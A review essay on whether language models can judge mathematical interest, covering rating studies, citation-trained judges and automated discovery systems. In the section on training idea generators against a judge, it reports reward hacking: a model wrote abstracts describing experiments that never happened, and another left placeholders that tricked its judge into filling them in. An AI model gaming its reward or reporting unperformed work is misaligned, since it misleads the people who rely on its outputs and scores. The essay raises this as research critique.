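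The true gap between people and models may be smaller than the measured one. One person's ten ratings contain a lot of noise, which lowers the correlation. If Mishra and colleagues averaged each model's 20 responses before calculating its correlation, they would have removed most of the noise. The question 28 + 13 also raises the correlations for both people and models, because it is both dull and easy. But noise and this one question are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.47 and 0.96.

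If the gap is real, it matters for any system that uses a model to choose problems. Such a system would tend to choose hard problems, which can be tedious. Most people find a long calculation by hand difficult, but few would call it interesting. Gangloff's judge must have captured more than difficulty in Mathlib, because it clearly improved the predictions and a measure of difficulty barely did. The judge was an older model with a different prompt, so the two results don't contradict each other.

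The reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought about the Prolific problems they rated as uninteresting. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the length of a model's reasoning could be a sign of interest. But since these models' ratings of interest and difficulty were nearly interchangeable, the length may only reflect how hard the problem was. The relationship disappeared on olympiad problems, perhaps because a model needs a long chain of thought just to understand them.

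### Reasons for finding a problem interesting

The study's second group of people was 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each rated four olympiad problems, but most problems received only one or two ratings, too few for a comparison with the models. The useful data are the competitors' views on 11 possible reasons for finding a problem interesting, such as an elegant solution, a surprising result or a connection with other areas. They rated each reason on a four-point scale from "not important" to "very important".

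The competitors' answers covered the whole scale for every reason. Mishra and colleagues asked each model the same question 50 times, and most models used only one or two points on the scale for a given reason. Only Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B reproduced the spread of the human answers well.

However, the two questions were worded differently. The competitors had to say how important each reason was for a problem to be interesting "to you". The models were asked, without those two words, how important each reason generally was. A well-informed person might also answer the second question the same way 50 times, since it is about something like a consensus. The difference in wording could explain much of the models' uniformity. It would be fairer to ask each model to answer as a particular competitor, or to estimate how many competitors would choose each option.

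The three most common reasons competitors gave for their ratings of specific problems were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution. The second reason makes sense in a competition for school students. Many research mathematicians wouldn't mind a problem that needs sophisticated techniques, and some would find it more interesting for that reason. A model that matched the competitors' ratings perfectly would have learned one community's taste, and it might need to use different criteria when advising a researcher.

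### Problems written by models

Mishra and colleagues also asked whether models can write problems that people enjoy. They had Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B Thinking and o3 each write 30 competition problems, then removed 12 invalid ones, all written by Mistral 7B. Thirty new participants then rated 24 of the remaining problems without knowing that models had written them. Each problem received 15 ratings.

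The average rating was 59.4 for Mistral 7B's problems, 62.5 for o3's and 62.8 for Qwen's. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the study found no sign that one model writes more interesting problems than another. With so few problems per model, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The comparison also favors Mistral 7B, because its invalid problems didn't lower its average. The participants didn't rate new human-written problems alongside the generated ones, so the scores don't show whether people would prefer a human's work.

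The favourite, by Qwen, asks how many four-digit numbers have the same digit sum in the odd positions as in the even ones. It averaged 82.6. One of Mistral 7B's problems came second in its batch with 75.3:

d = −2w + 17, 2d − 6w − 6 = 0, −4i = 2u + 2, −10 = −i + u

The problem asks for the remainder when d is divided by i. As printed, the equations give d = 11.4 and i = 3, so there is no remainder in the ordinary whole-number sense. The problem still passed the validity check, and the raters evidently liked it. People can find a problem interesting without solving it, which is normal in research, but here a high rating may reflect how a problem looks more than its content.

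The models did poorly at predicting these ratings. The best was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.336 with people's (an R² of about 0.11), which was not statistically significant. Models that had agreed well with people about the human-written problems did no better than the others.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the models struggled because machine-written problems differ from human ones. When they mapped the problems by similarity of text, the two kinds formed largely separate clusters. Part of the drop may also come from the choice of problems and noise in the human ratings. All 24 problems came from requests for interesting ones, so a model couldn't raise its correlation simply by giving low ratings to questions like 28 + 13. The average ratings were also noisy, with confidence intervals of 16 to 31 points for the highest- and lowest-rated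 problems. Still, the averages ranged from 43.5 to 82.6, which left plenty of variation to predict.

This weakness matters in practice for systems that generate conjectures and use a language model to select the best, because the model has to rate machine-written mathematics well. The evidence comes from only 24 school-level problems, but it gives no reason to assume that a model that rates human-written problems well will also rate machine-written ones well.

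### Newer models and expert raters

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with the much stronger models released since, or with research mathematicians. The closest recent evidence concerns research ideas in other subjects. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 machine-generated ideas from 12 fields on qualities such as importance and novelty. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, so stronger models may well agree more closely with human ratings of mathematical problems too.

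*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports similar numbers for 50 research proposals. Two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.56 with each other, and the three best language-model judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the two. The comparison favors the judges, because an average is easier to match than one person's scores. A third expert whose scores had a correlation of 0.56 with those of each of the first two would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average.

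The problem of spread also appears outside mathematics. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas with those of three models from 2025. The experts rated weak ideas harshly, while the models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale. Explicitly encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 on a scale from 1 to 9. When the models compared two ideas directly, they predicted the experts' preferences somewhat better, with scores of 0.53 to 0.61, but their choices changed when the researchers rephrased the question in a logically equivalent way. A middling score from such a model could mean that experts would find the idea mediocre, or that half would love it and half would reject it.

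## Training models on citations and other verdicts of a research community

Nobody had trained the models in the rating studies to judge mathematics. Such training takes many examples of good and bad work, and paying experts to rate thousands of papers would be expensive. Citations are free and plentiful, and in mathematics they have a fairly narrow meaning. *Citations versus expert opinions* (Smolinsky, Sage and colleagues, 2020) explains that mathematicians cite mainly to credit the theorems a proof uses and to persuade readers that a problem is interesting.

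### Learning from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million arXiv papers posted through the end of 2024. The papers in each pair come from the same arXiv subcategory and about the same date. One has at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap is at least 30% of the larger count. A paper with 20 citations could be paired with one that has 12, but not one that has 15. Only 32,182 of the pairs (4.5%) are from mathematics, while 83% are from physics.

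The first model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model answers each question eight times, and training makes the answers with rewards above the average of those eight more likely.

The second model, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. An unpublished idea has no citations, so the judge supplies the reward. The model writes G ideas from the same starting paper, the judge compares every pair of them, and each idea's reward is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins:

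rᵢ = (1 / (G − 1)) · Σ s(i, j), summed over all j ≠ i

Here s(i, j) is 1 if the judge picks idea i over idea j, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in a group of four, A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. The rewards are 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. Training subtracts their mean of ½ and divides by their standard deviation of about 0.37, which gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The model then becomes more likely to write ideas like A and B, and less likely to write ones like C and D. The mean is ½ for every group, so the best of four poor ideas gets the same reward as the best of four excellent ones.

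### Results for mathematics

The main test used 1,000 new pairs with wider gaps, in which one paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. Tong and colleagues showed the model each pair in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if the model was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The table gives the percentages for mathematics.

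| Model | Before training | Trained on all fields | Trained on computer science only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 82.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 79.9 | 89.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.5 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | – | – |

The best judge beat GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general model that OpenAI has since replaced. The percentages imply that the test contained 204 mathematics pairs, so the lead is ten pairs and could be due to chance.

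Some of the gain from training may come from more consistent answers. Before training, Qwen3-4B may have contradicted itself on many of the pairs it lost. If it did so on all of them, it was right in 85.6% of single presentations, while the trained model is only certain to have been right in at least 82.8%. That is an extreme case, but contradictions clearly matter for small models. The smallest model scored 6.4% on mathematics before training, far below a coin flip, probably because it tended to choose by position.

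Tong and colleagues also tested the judges on papers from 2025, using citation counts from July 2026. On 104 mathematics pairs, training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 69.2% to 89.4% and that of Qwen3-30B from 77.9% to 86.5%. Alibaba released both models in the middle of 2025, so their pretraining data may have included some of these papers. The pretraining data of the older Qwen2.5 models could not have included them, and after training the best of those models reached 76.9% on the same pairs and the largest reached 73.1%. Prior exposure can't fully explain the higher Qwen3 scores, because the trained Qwen3 models still scored 80% to 81% on papers posted from September 2025 onwards. But that test used 194 pairs from all fields, and only a small part of them can be mathematics.

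These scores would be lower for randomly chosen papers, because the tests leave out pairs with similar citation counts. In *PreScience* (2026), the best method's forecasts of a paper's citations over its first 12 months had a correlation of only 0.44 with the actual counts. The 2025 test also covers only early reception, since its papers had about 7 to 19 months to collect citations.

### What the models could already do

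Before it had any training on citation pairs, Qwen3-30B picked the more cited paper in 79.9% of mathematics pairs when shown the two papers in both orders and required to choose correctly each time. All eight open-weight models that Tong and colleagues trained had scored higher on mathematics than on any other field before that training. Ordinary training had evidently enabled them to predict fairly well which mathematical abstracts attract citations.

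Memory accounts for part of this. In a computer science example, the trained 30B judge's explanation for its choice mentions that the paper has over 10,000 citations. But before citation training, Qwen2.5-32B, the model Gangloff used as a judge, already scored 67.3% on the 2025 mathematics papers, which it cannot have read. Training raised that to 73.1%, six more pairs out of 104, so the model already had most of its ability on new mathematics. Smaller models gained more. The ability these models had before citation training may not come entirely from pretraining, because developers had already fine-tuned them to follow instructions.

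The last column of the table shows that little of the added skill is specific to mathematics. Qwen2.5-32B did as well on mathematics after training only on computer science papers as after training on every field. The two Qwen3 models scored 4.9 and 6.4 points higher with the full data, but that data set is nearly ten times as large, so the extra gain need not come from the mathematics pairs.

In one pair of pure mathematics papers from 2014, the first proves the Yoneda lemma, a basic result of category theory, for a particular model of infinity-categories. The second proves a structural theorem about coderived categories, a tool of homological algebra. The 4B judge chose the first paper, writing that foundational results attract citations. The 30B judge correctly chose the second. It described the first as one lemma in one specialised setting and predicted that the second paper's methods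 would be useful in algebraic geometry and representation theory. This reasoning resembles what a well-read colleague might say after skimming both abstracts, though a model's written reasons are not always what produced its answer.

### What citations record besides merit

A paper can collect citations because its field is large, its author is famous or its topic is fashionable. Matching by subcategory and date removes the largest differences between fields, but within a subcategory such as combinatorics, some topics still have many more researchers than others. Tong and colleagues therefore built 245 pairs of papers with similar titles and abstracts. To control for reputation, they built another 541 pairs in which the same computer science professor was linked to both papers. Training the Qwen3 models still improved their accuracy by 8 to 12 points on both sets.

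These controls make it unlikely that the judges learned only to recognise popular topics or prestigious groups. They don't establish this for mathematics, because the professors were all computer scientists. Two papers by one person can also differ in how fashionable they are.

The judges also improved on measures they had not trained on. Qwen3-30B rose from 76.8% to 88.5% at picking the machine-learning paper that conference reviewers had rated higher, although most of these pairs matched a highly rated paper with a poorly rated one. It rose from 78.1% to 86.3% at picking the paper with more attention on social media, in the news and elsewhere online. The gain on reviews suggests that the judge learned something about quality as experts see it, but the gain on online attention is what one would expect if it had learned what is fashionable.

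Mathematics allows an unusually direct comparison between citations and expert opinion, because from 1995 to 2006 the editors of *Mathematical Reviews*, with outside advice, gave "featured reviews" to especially important articles soon after they appeared. Among about 164,000 mathematics articles, Smolinsky and colleagues compared the 734 that had featured reviews with the 1,559 that had more than 100 citations. The two groups shared 122 articles. Smolinsky and colleagues call the correlation, which was at most 0.11, negligible. That seems too strong, because two unrelated selections of these sizes would share only about seven articles. Citations do contain information about what experts admire, but five sixths of the experts' choices were missing from the most cited 1%.

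Low citation counts also make citation statistics in mathematics easy to manipulate. *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics* (2025) warns that a few people citing themselves or one another can badly distort them. The data company Clarivate dropped mathematics from its list of highly cited researchers in 2023 and restored it two years later with stricter checks. One of its analysts told Retraction Watch, in *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers* (2025), that a single topic had been "taking over all of mathematics" and that there were signs of gaming. In Tong and colleagues' data, a gap of eight citations is enough to create a training pair, so a small group of authors could cause a paper to be wrongly labelled the winner.

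Citations may also come to reflect the preferences of language models. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) found that models from different companies shared a preference for certain papers. This preference was predictable from the text, and human experts choosing from the same papers did not show it. If researchers let models pick their references, a judge trained on the resulting citations will partly learn the taste of earlier models.

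### Using the judge to train a model that proposes ideas

Faults in the judge matter more once another model is trained on its verdicts. Tong and colleagues compared Scientific Thinker's ideas with those of the same model before training. Three other language models voted on which idea would have more citations, and they chose the trained 30B model's idea for 81.5% of the starting papers. When an untrained 4B model supplied the reward in place of Scientific Judge, the figure was still 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimising for a language model's judgements, and a smaller part from what the judge had learned from citations.

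No human expert rated the ideas, and nobody carried them out. In a published example, the model's "idea" is an abstract reporting successful experiments that had never taken place. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes the same danger in a similar system, where the idea generator found many ways to earn a high score without a better idea. In one, it left placeholders in its text, which led the judge to fill them in from the real paper's abstract, provided for comparison.

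### Learning from publication decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate, depend on an author's connections and are not available to a reviewer deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. They trained models to predict the prestige of the journal that published an idea. The study covers eight social sciences and no mathematics. For each article, the model was given a short pitch containing the research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, author or journal, and chose one of four prestige tiers. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

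With only 2,000 to 5,600 training examples per field, the best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited people:

| Evaluator in management | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
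| Same kind of data, reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 40.3% |
| Average of 11 leading general models | 31.1% |

The 48 editors and board members may be no worse than the model at judging ideas. The test scored answers against the journal's tier, and the model was trained on 4,479 labelled examples, while each expert rated eight pitches. The comparison also leaves out 31 of the 120 pitches because the experts' votes on them tied.

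Gong and colleagues conclude that general models, however capable, lack the field's standards, but another of their results suggests a milder conclusion. When GPT-4.1 only had to pick the better placed of two pitches, it was right 76.0% of the time without special training and 84.3% with it. It could already rank many ideas, and seems mainly to have lacked a sense of where the field separates one tier from the next. The experts had similar difficulty, agreeing moderately on order but hardly at all on exact tiers. The difference between ranking ideas and assigning them to tiers also helps explain why untrained models looked so much better in Tong and colleagues' study, which used only pairs.

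Journal tiers are also an imperfect training signal. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on new articles, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on recent ones. The older model placed articles in the top tier about 50% too often because standards had risen. Gong and colleagues checked the tiers against citation statistics in seven of the eight fields, so the tiers are not independent of citations either.

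They leave open whether the method would work in the natural sciences and mathematics. Mathematics looks promising because, as Smolinsky and colleagues report, mathematicians agree more closely on which journals matter than citation statistics would suggest. Articles in the *Annals of Mathematics*, which has the most demanding standards, were less likely to be highly cited than articles with featured reviews. A judge trained on mathematics journals might therefore learn a noticeably different taste from one trained on citations.

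### Learning one scientist's taste

Citations and journal tiers both average over many people. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to predict the choices of individual researchers, which the study by Mishra and colleagues left untested. Their system scores each proposal for generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. It then predicts a choice between two proposals from

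U = w · x + adjustments

where x lists the differences between their scores and w says how much each criterion matters. The adjustments apply only in particular circumstances. Suppose proposal A scores two points higher than B for novelty and one point lower for generality. Someone who weights the two equally gets U = 2 − 1 = 1 and chooses A. Someone who weights generality three times as heavily gets 2 − 3 = −1 and chooses B.

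The system starts with weights meant to represent researchers in general, learned from the verdicts of a panel of language models, and then adapts them to one person. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 choices for the adaptation and 10 more for testing. Answers counted as correct only if they were right in both orders, and confident choices had more weight. The adapted system scored 0.693, and the best rival method scored 0.642. The general weights alone scored 0.680, so adapting to the individual added 0.013, equivalent to roughly one of the 70 test choices. When the same adaptation started from Tong and colleagues' judge, the score was 0.644.

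Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, so no single ranking could match both researchers' choices. These differences are real, but the test is too small to show how well a model can learn them. Gangloff also found only a small benefit from knowing a mathematician's past choices.

### Mathematics or sociology

Forecasting a paper's reception takes both mathematical and social knowledge. Predicting that a theorem about coderived categories will be useful in representation theory requires knowing how those subjects connect. Predicting its citations also requires knowing how many people work in that field and what they tend to cite. The judges saw only titles and abstracts, so they could not have relied on the quality of a proof.

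The model's mathematical knowledge probably came mostly from earlier training. Citation pairs from computer science improved its forecasts for mathematics, though they can hardly teach it about homological algebra. They can teach it how research communities reward general tools and active topics, and how to make such forecasts consistently.

The featured reviews would allow a sharper test. Experts singled out 612 articles that are not among the highly cited, while another 1,437 highly cited articles had no featured review. Researchers could pair articles from the two groups by subject and year, then ask a model which article in each pair has more citations and, separately, which one the editors chose. A model that relied on a single measure of prominence would give the same answer to both questions. A model that answered both correctly would have learned that experts and the wider readership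 reward different things. Because the articles are at least twenty years old and some are famous, a convincing test would need new expert choices about papers outside the model's training data.

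## Systems that look for new mathematics with and without human examples

The judges trained on citations rank work that somebody has already chosen to do, whereas a program that searches for new mathematics has to choose among thousands of statements that nobody has read. One criterion that Barkeshli and colleagues set for an autonomous discoverer is that it should select a few of its proposals as discoveries and give reasons for the selection. Programmers can write the rules for selection by hand, look for a measure that needs no human examples, or ask a language model what people would find interesting.

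### Rules written by hand

Douglas Lenat's AM, short for Automated Mathematician, explored elementary set theory and number theory in the 1970s. It followed 243 hand-written rules of thumb, according to *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025). For example, AM rated a concept more highly if it was linked to concepts it already rated highly. AM arrived at the prime numbers and conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* that AM didn't try to prove its conjectures. AM judged them by its rules and the examples it had collected.

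Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and links. It kept a conjecture only if earlier ones did not imply it. For example, if it had conjectured that one quantity never exceeds another, it discarded the weaker claim that the first never exceeds the second plus one. Its descendants, such as TxGraffiti, can test an inequality against a table of graphs with very little computation. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that people still have to decide whether the inequalities that pass are interesting.

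Simon Colton's HR, from around 2000, scored concepts on several measures. One was applicability, the fraction of known objects that are examples of the concept:

applicability = examples / (examples + non-examples)

Among the numbers from 1 to 100, the primes score 0.25, the even numbers 0.5, and the numbers equal to themselves 1. On its own, this rule would favour the most trivial concepts, so HR combined it with others, such as a preference for concepts that take few steps to construct.

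Rules like these put the programmer's taste directly into the program. They are easy to inspect, but they can only reward what the programmer thought of.

### Starting from the axioms

Poesia and colleagues tried to do without human examples. Their system, MINIMO, starts with the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory and a small untrained language model, whose weights are random. At each step, a filter limits the model to symbols that can continue a well-formed statement, so even before training it produces grammatical conjectures. MINIMO generates 200 conjectures per round and searches for a proof of each.

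MINIMO is designed to pose problems that are hard but still provable. It measures difficulty by how low a probability the model assigned to the proof it found. A four-step proof has a probability of 1/16 if the model gave each step a probability of one half, and 1/4,096 if it gave each step one eighth. MINIMO labels a statement hard if its proof is among the least likely 10%, trivial if it is among the most likely 50%, and easy otherwise. The model then trains on the labeled statements so that MINIMO can prompt it for hard ones. As the model gets better at proving, statements that used to be hard become easy, and it has to find new hard ones.

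At first, MINIMO proves only 10% to 20% of its conjectures, so it also learns from failed proof searches. For example, a search for a proof that 2 + 1 = 0 may prove along the way that 2 + 1 = 3, which becomes a new training example. Without this step, the system soon proposed only easy conjectures.

After five rounds, the average proof in group theory had grown from 2.67 steps to 5. MINIMO had also become better at proving theorems that people had chosen, namely 35 laws of logic from a textbook by Stephen Kleene and ten levels of a game that teaches formal proof. Only the final version could prove, for instance, that "if and only if" is transitive. Practice on self-made problems therefore carried over to human ones. But Poesia and colleagues supplied these theorems as goals, so the test doesn't show whether MINIMO would ever have picked out Kleene's laws itself.

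Its own choices are discouraging. In group theory, where e is the identity element, the conjecture with the longest proof was

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

Multiplying by e changes nothing, so the conclusion just restates the assumption, yet the proof takes nine steps. Poesia and colleagues trace the problem to MINIMO never adding theorems or definitions to its library. It has to prove everything from the axioms, and the simplest way to make a statement harder is to make it longer. This weakness may be specific to MINIMO's design, but barely provable statements would be an odd target even with a growing library. As Gangloff notes, how hard a theorem is for a given prover depends as much on the prover as on the theorem.

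*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) describes a contest between two agents. One proposes statements and gets its largest reward when a statement is provable enough. The other tries to prevent this by controlling which data the first can see. The system rediscovered homology, a standard way of describing the holes in a shape. Homology is much more impressive than anything MINIMO proposed, but people had built the environment to model the objects and proofs of a particular phase of research, so the agents started close to the answer.

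### Evolving a measure of interest

Tsoukalas and colleagues kept HR's way of building concepts but had a computer search for the measure of interestingness. Their environment, FERMAT, starts with a few definitions and applies nine rules for making new definitions and four for making conjectures. One rule puts "there is" in front of a condition. Applied to "x times z equals y", it gives "there is a z such that x times z equals y", which means that x divides y. Another rule counts the objects that satisfy a condition. Applied to divisibility, it gives the number of divisors, and the primes are the numbers with exactly two divisors. These concepts are only a few steps from multiplication because the rules are ones that mathematicians use all the time.

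The measure of interest is a short Python program that scores each concept to guide which ones FERMAT develops. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes new programs based on the most successful earlier ones. A program succeeds if it leads FERMAT to many items on a fixed list. The list for number theory has 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from a textbook, and the list for a finite field with 27 elements has 67 chosen items. This evolutionary method is known as FunSearch. Tsoukalas and colleagues tried it in a basic form and in a version called EvoAbstract, which also collects useful subroutines. The table gives the average number of listed items that FERMAT found in a 60-second run.

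| Measure of interest | Starting from zero and "next number" | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Fewest construction steps (from HR) | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Written by GPT-4o, average of 64 | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| Written by GPT-4o, best of 64 | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| Evolved with FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
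| Evolved with EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Evolution clearly helped. FERMAT developed addition, multiplication and divisibility from zero and "next number", and it reached powers and primes from basic arithmetic. Even so, 24 items are only 13% of the list, and FERMAT found few of the listed conjectures. Its best measures scored equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant or empty statements. In the finite field, it found the operation of adding an element to itself three times, but not the conjecture that the result is always zero.

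GPT-4o's measures were surprisingly poor, on average little better than random choices and worse than HR's one-line preference for simplicity. They tended to reward concepts with many construction steps and many connections. This was a sensible idea, since depth was the best single predictor of which theorems people had singled out in Mathlib. But people had built Mathlib towards results they wanted, whereas an undirected search produces many deep concepts that lead to nothing interesting. A measure that describes finished mathematics well can therefore be a poor guide in a search for new mathematics. The list also favours simplicity, since a program can reach only elementary items in a minute.

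HR's measure of novelty did about as badly as random choices, though this may not be a fair test of HR. In the formula Tsoukalas and colleagues print, a concept scores higher when more other concepts have exactly the same examples, which is the opposite of novelty.

Gangloff describes FERMAT as scoring a measure by how many concepts the measure produces, but only concepts on the human list count. FERMAT therefore learns what the textbook contains by trial and error rather than from the text. Tsoukalas and colleagues used the same list to select the measures and to evaluate them, so the scores don't show whether an evolved measure would find good concepts that the list omits. Holding back half of the list would be an easy way to check.

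### Selecting by the length of the proof

*Learning to discover interesting mathematics* (2026), by Patel and colleagues, uses a simpler criterion. According to Gangloff, the system selects theorems by the ratio of proof length to statement length, and Patel and colleagues check this ratio against how much each theorem helps compress the rest of the library. Both measures are mathematical, so neither requires human ratings.

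Like other compression scores, the ratio still depends on which terms people have defined. Aksenov and colleagues point out that writing out every definition in full would strongly favour theorems like Fermat's Last Theorem, which has an elementary statement but a proof that relies on the theory of elliptic curves. The ratio also undervalues some useful work, such as a reformulation that has a short proof but shortens many later ones.

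Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio doesn't reward connections between distant fields. Gangloff tried to measure such distances in Mathlib by how rarely the library uses two fields together and how rarely papers belong to both. Neither measure improved predictions of which theorems people single out in a model that already included the number of fields each theorem draws on. This may be because a valuable connection attracts so much later work that the two fields no longer look distant. Testing this properly would require knowing when each pair of fields was first connected.

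So far, systems that learn without human text have reached results that people value mainly at the level of a first course, and usually with a lot of human help. People chose the axioms, the test, and rules or data that put certain concepts within reach. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures* (Wernhard, 2026) generates theorems from axioms without a goal, but takes its benchmark from Metamath, a library that people wrote. These results don't show that human text is necessary, because the experiments are small, and MINIMO trained for only five rounds. TongGeometry's search did find competition problems, though people had to pick them out.

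### Asking a language model what is interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues against using any formula to measure interest. A program rewarded for novelty, for example, can produce endless variations that differ only superficially. The paper proposes using a language model instead, because people often write about what interests or bores them and the model has read a great deal of this writing. The method's full name is "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness".

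OMNI is a clear example from outside mathematics. In one experiment, an agent learns to play Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. OMNI first gives more weight to tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. It then gives GPT-3 a list of the tasks the agent already does well, along with some examples of interesting choices, and GPT-3 labels each remaining task as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the weight of every task that GPT-3 labels boring by 0.001.

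Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were extremely difficult. The boring tasks were repetitions, such as collecting five pieces of wood instead of one. An agent making equal progress on all 105 easier tasks would spend 14% of its practice on the interesting ones. If GPT-3 judged perfectly which tasks were interesting, that share would rise to 99.4%. Agents trained with OMNI outperformed agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

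This shows that a language model's judgment can usefully guide a search, but it is weak evidence about taste, because the experimenters decided what was boring and chose cases that almost anyone would recognise. The mathematical equivalent of collecting five pieces of wood is a pointless special case of a theorem. Gangloff's judge often failed to reject dull variants of theorems, but it had to rate each statement separately, whereas GPT-3 could see what the agent had already mastered, which makes repetition much easier to spot. Gangloff suggests that a mathematical explorer should likewise compare variants, for instance by what each helps to prove.

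### Generating conjectures with language models

Several systems from 2026 use language models both to propose conjectures and to judge them. In *MECA* (2026), explorer agents develop a conjecture and a possible reason it is true, and critic agents assess its validity and research value. *Moonshine* (2026) presents an agent that started from the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps, and formulated a version for a class of neural networks. Mathematicians had already decided that the original was worth attention, so much of the agent's taste came from them.

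In July 2026 Wong, Zeng and colleagues described a more ambitious system in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, whose subtitle mentions a quest for the next Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's GPT Pro first looks for areas with promising partial results and drafts conjectures in them. With a different prompt, it then scores each draft from 0 to 10 for how fundamental, novel and potentially significant it is. Finally, a script turns the draft into a Lean statement, and two automatic tools try to prove it.

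The best of the 20 candidates, which scored 8.5 on all three criteria, is the claim that one mechanism explains when random constraint problems become unsolvable, when algorithms fail on them and when proofs about them become long. All 20 passed Lean's checks, and neither tool proved any of them. Wong and colleagues treat this as a sign that the candidates are meaningful and nontrivial.

The Lean statements do not support that conclusion. The one for the top candidate is, in outline, that every object in the class "C013.object_class" that has the proxy "C013.proxy_object" and four numbered invariants also has the relation "C013.relation". It does not describe a constraint problem or an algorithm. Lean can confirm that such a statement is well-formed, but unless the labels have definitions that the printed statements omit, the tools have no mathematics to work with. Two of the 20 candidates,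 a "screening draft" and a list of three research directions, also passed. GPT Pro gave both a 2 on every criterion, so its ratings contain some information. But no mathematician rated the candidates, and the high scores are one model's opinion of its own proposals.

*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, November 2026) bases its method on how mathematicians extend earlier theorems, by weakening an assumption, strengthening a conclusion or moving to a new setting. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 starts from one paper and follows its citations backward and forward. It splits each relevant theorem into setting, hypotheses and conclusion, and records what changed from one theorem to the next and which new idea made the change possible. The agent uses the resulting graph to find a possible next step, drafts a conjecture and searches for earlier versions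 of it. A second agent had the same model, tools and $7 budget but no prescribed method.

One starting paper concerned Wythoff Nim, a game where two players take counters from two piles, either any number from one pile or equal numbers from both. Whoever takes the last counter wins. The paper proves that if someone relabels finitely many positions as wins or losses, the losing positions eventually return to their usual pattern, shifted by a whole number. Both agents tried to extend this to a family of related games and found that whole-number shifts no longer fit. The unconstrained agent went back to the original game and proposed a narrower refinement. The agent with the graph found a 2009 paper in which the shifts were fractions, and conjectured a formula that covers both results. Bringing separate cases under one description in this way is close to von Neumann's idea of elegance.

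Kambhamettu and colleagues compared the two agents on 30 starting papers. Three language models from different companies chose which conjecture in each pair would contribute more to its field, and a choice counted only if it stayed the same when the order was reversed. The agent with the graph won 50 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 11, so it won 63% of the decided cases. The 95% confidence interval is 52% to 73%, or 47% to 79% if each paper counts as one observation. The models rated the graph agent's conjectures as more significant, ambitious and insightful, but rated the other agent's as more plausible in 68% of decided judgments.

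A mathematician who had written 12 of the starting papers also compared the conjectures, without knowing which agent had produced them, and preferred the graph's in 8 of 12 cases. This agrees with the models' judgments, but coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about 39% of the time. None of the conjectures has a proof yet.

### Human taste or the generator's own

A language model that judges machine-written conjectures could be predicting what mathematicians would value, or it could be favouring what similar models tend to write. We can't tell which is true of the system by Wong and colleagues, because the same model writes and judges the conjectures. Kambhamettu and colleagues partly address this problem. The same model wrote both conjectures in every pair, so a general preference for Claude's style cannot explain why one set won. The judges came from three companies and largely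 agreed.

The models could still share a bias. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that language models may favour conjectures that sound ambitious, and the results fit that pattern. The best evidence that the preference isn't purely artificial is that the mathematician agreed with the majority of the models on 9 of the 12 pairs. If agreement on each pair were a coin toss, nine or more agreements would happen about 7% of the time. That is encouraging for a first test, but it concerns one person's view of follow-ups to their own papers. Another reason for caution is that models good at matching people's ratings of human-written competition problems did poorly on machine-written ones.

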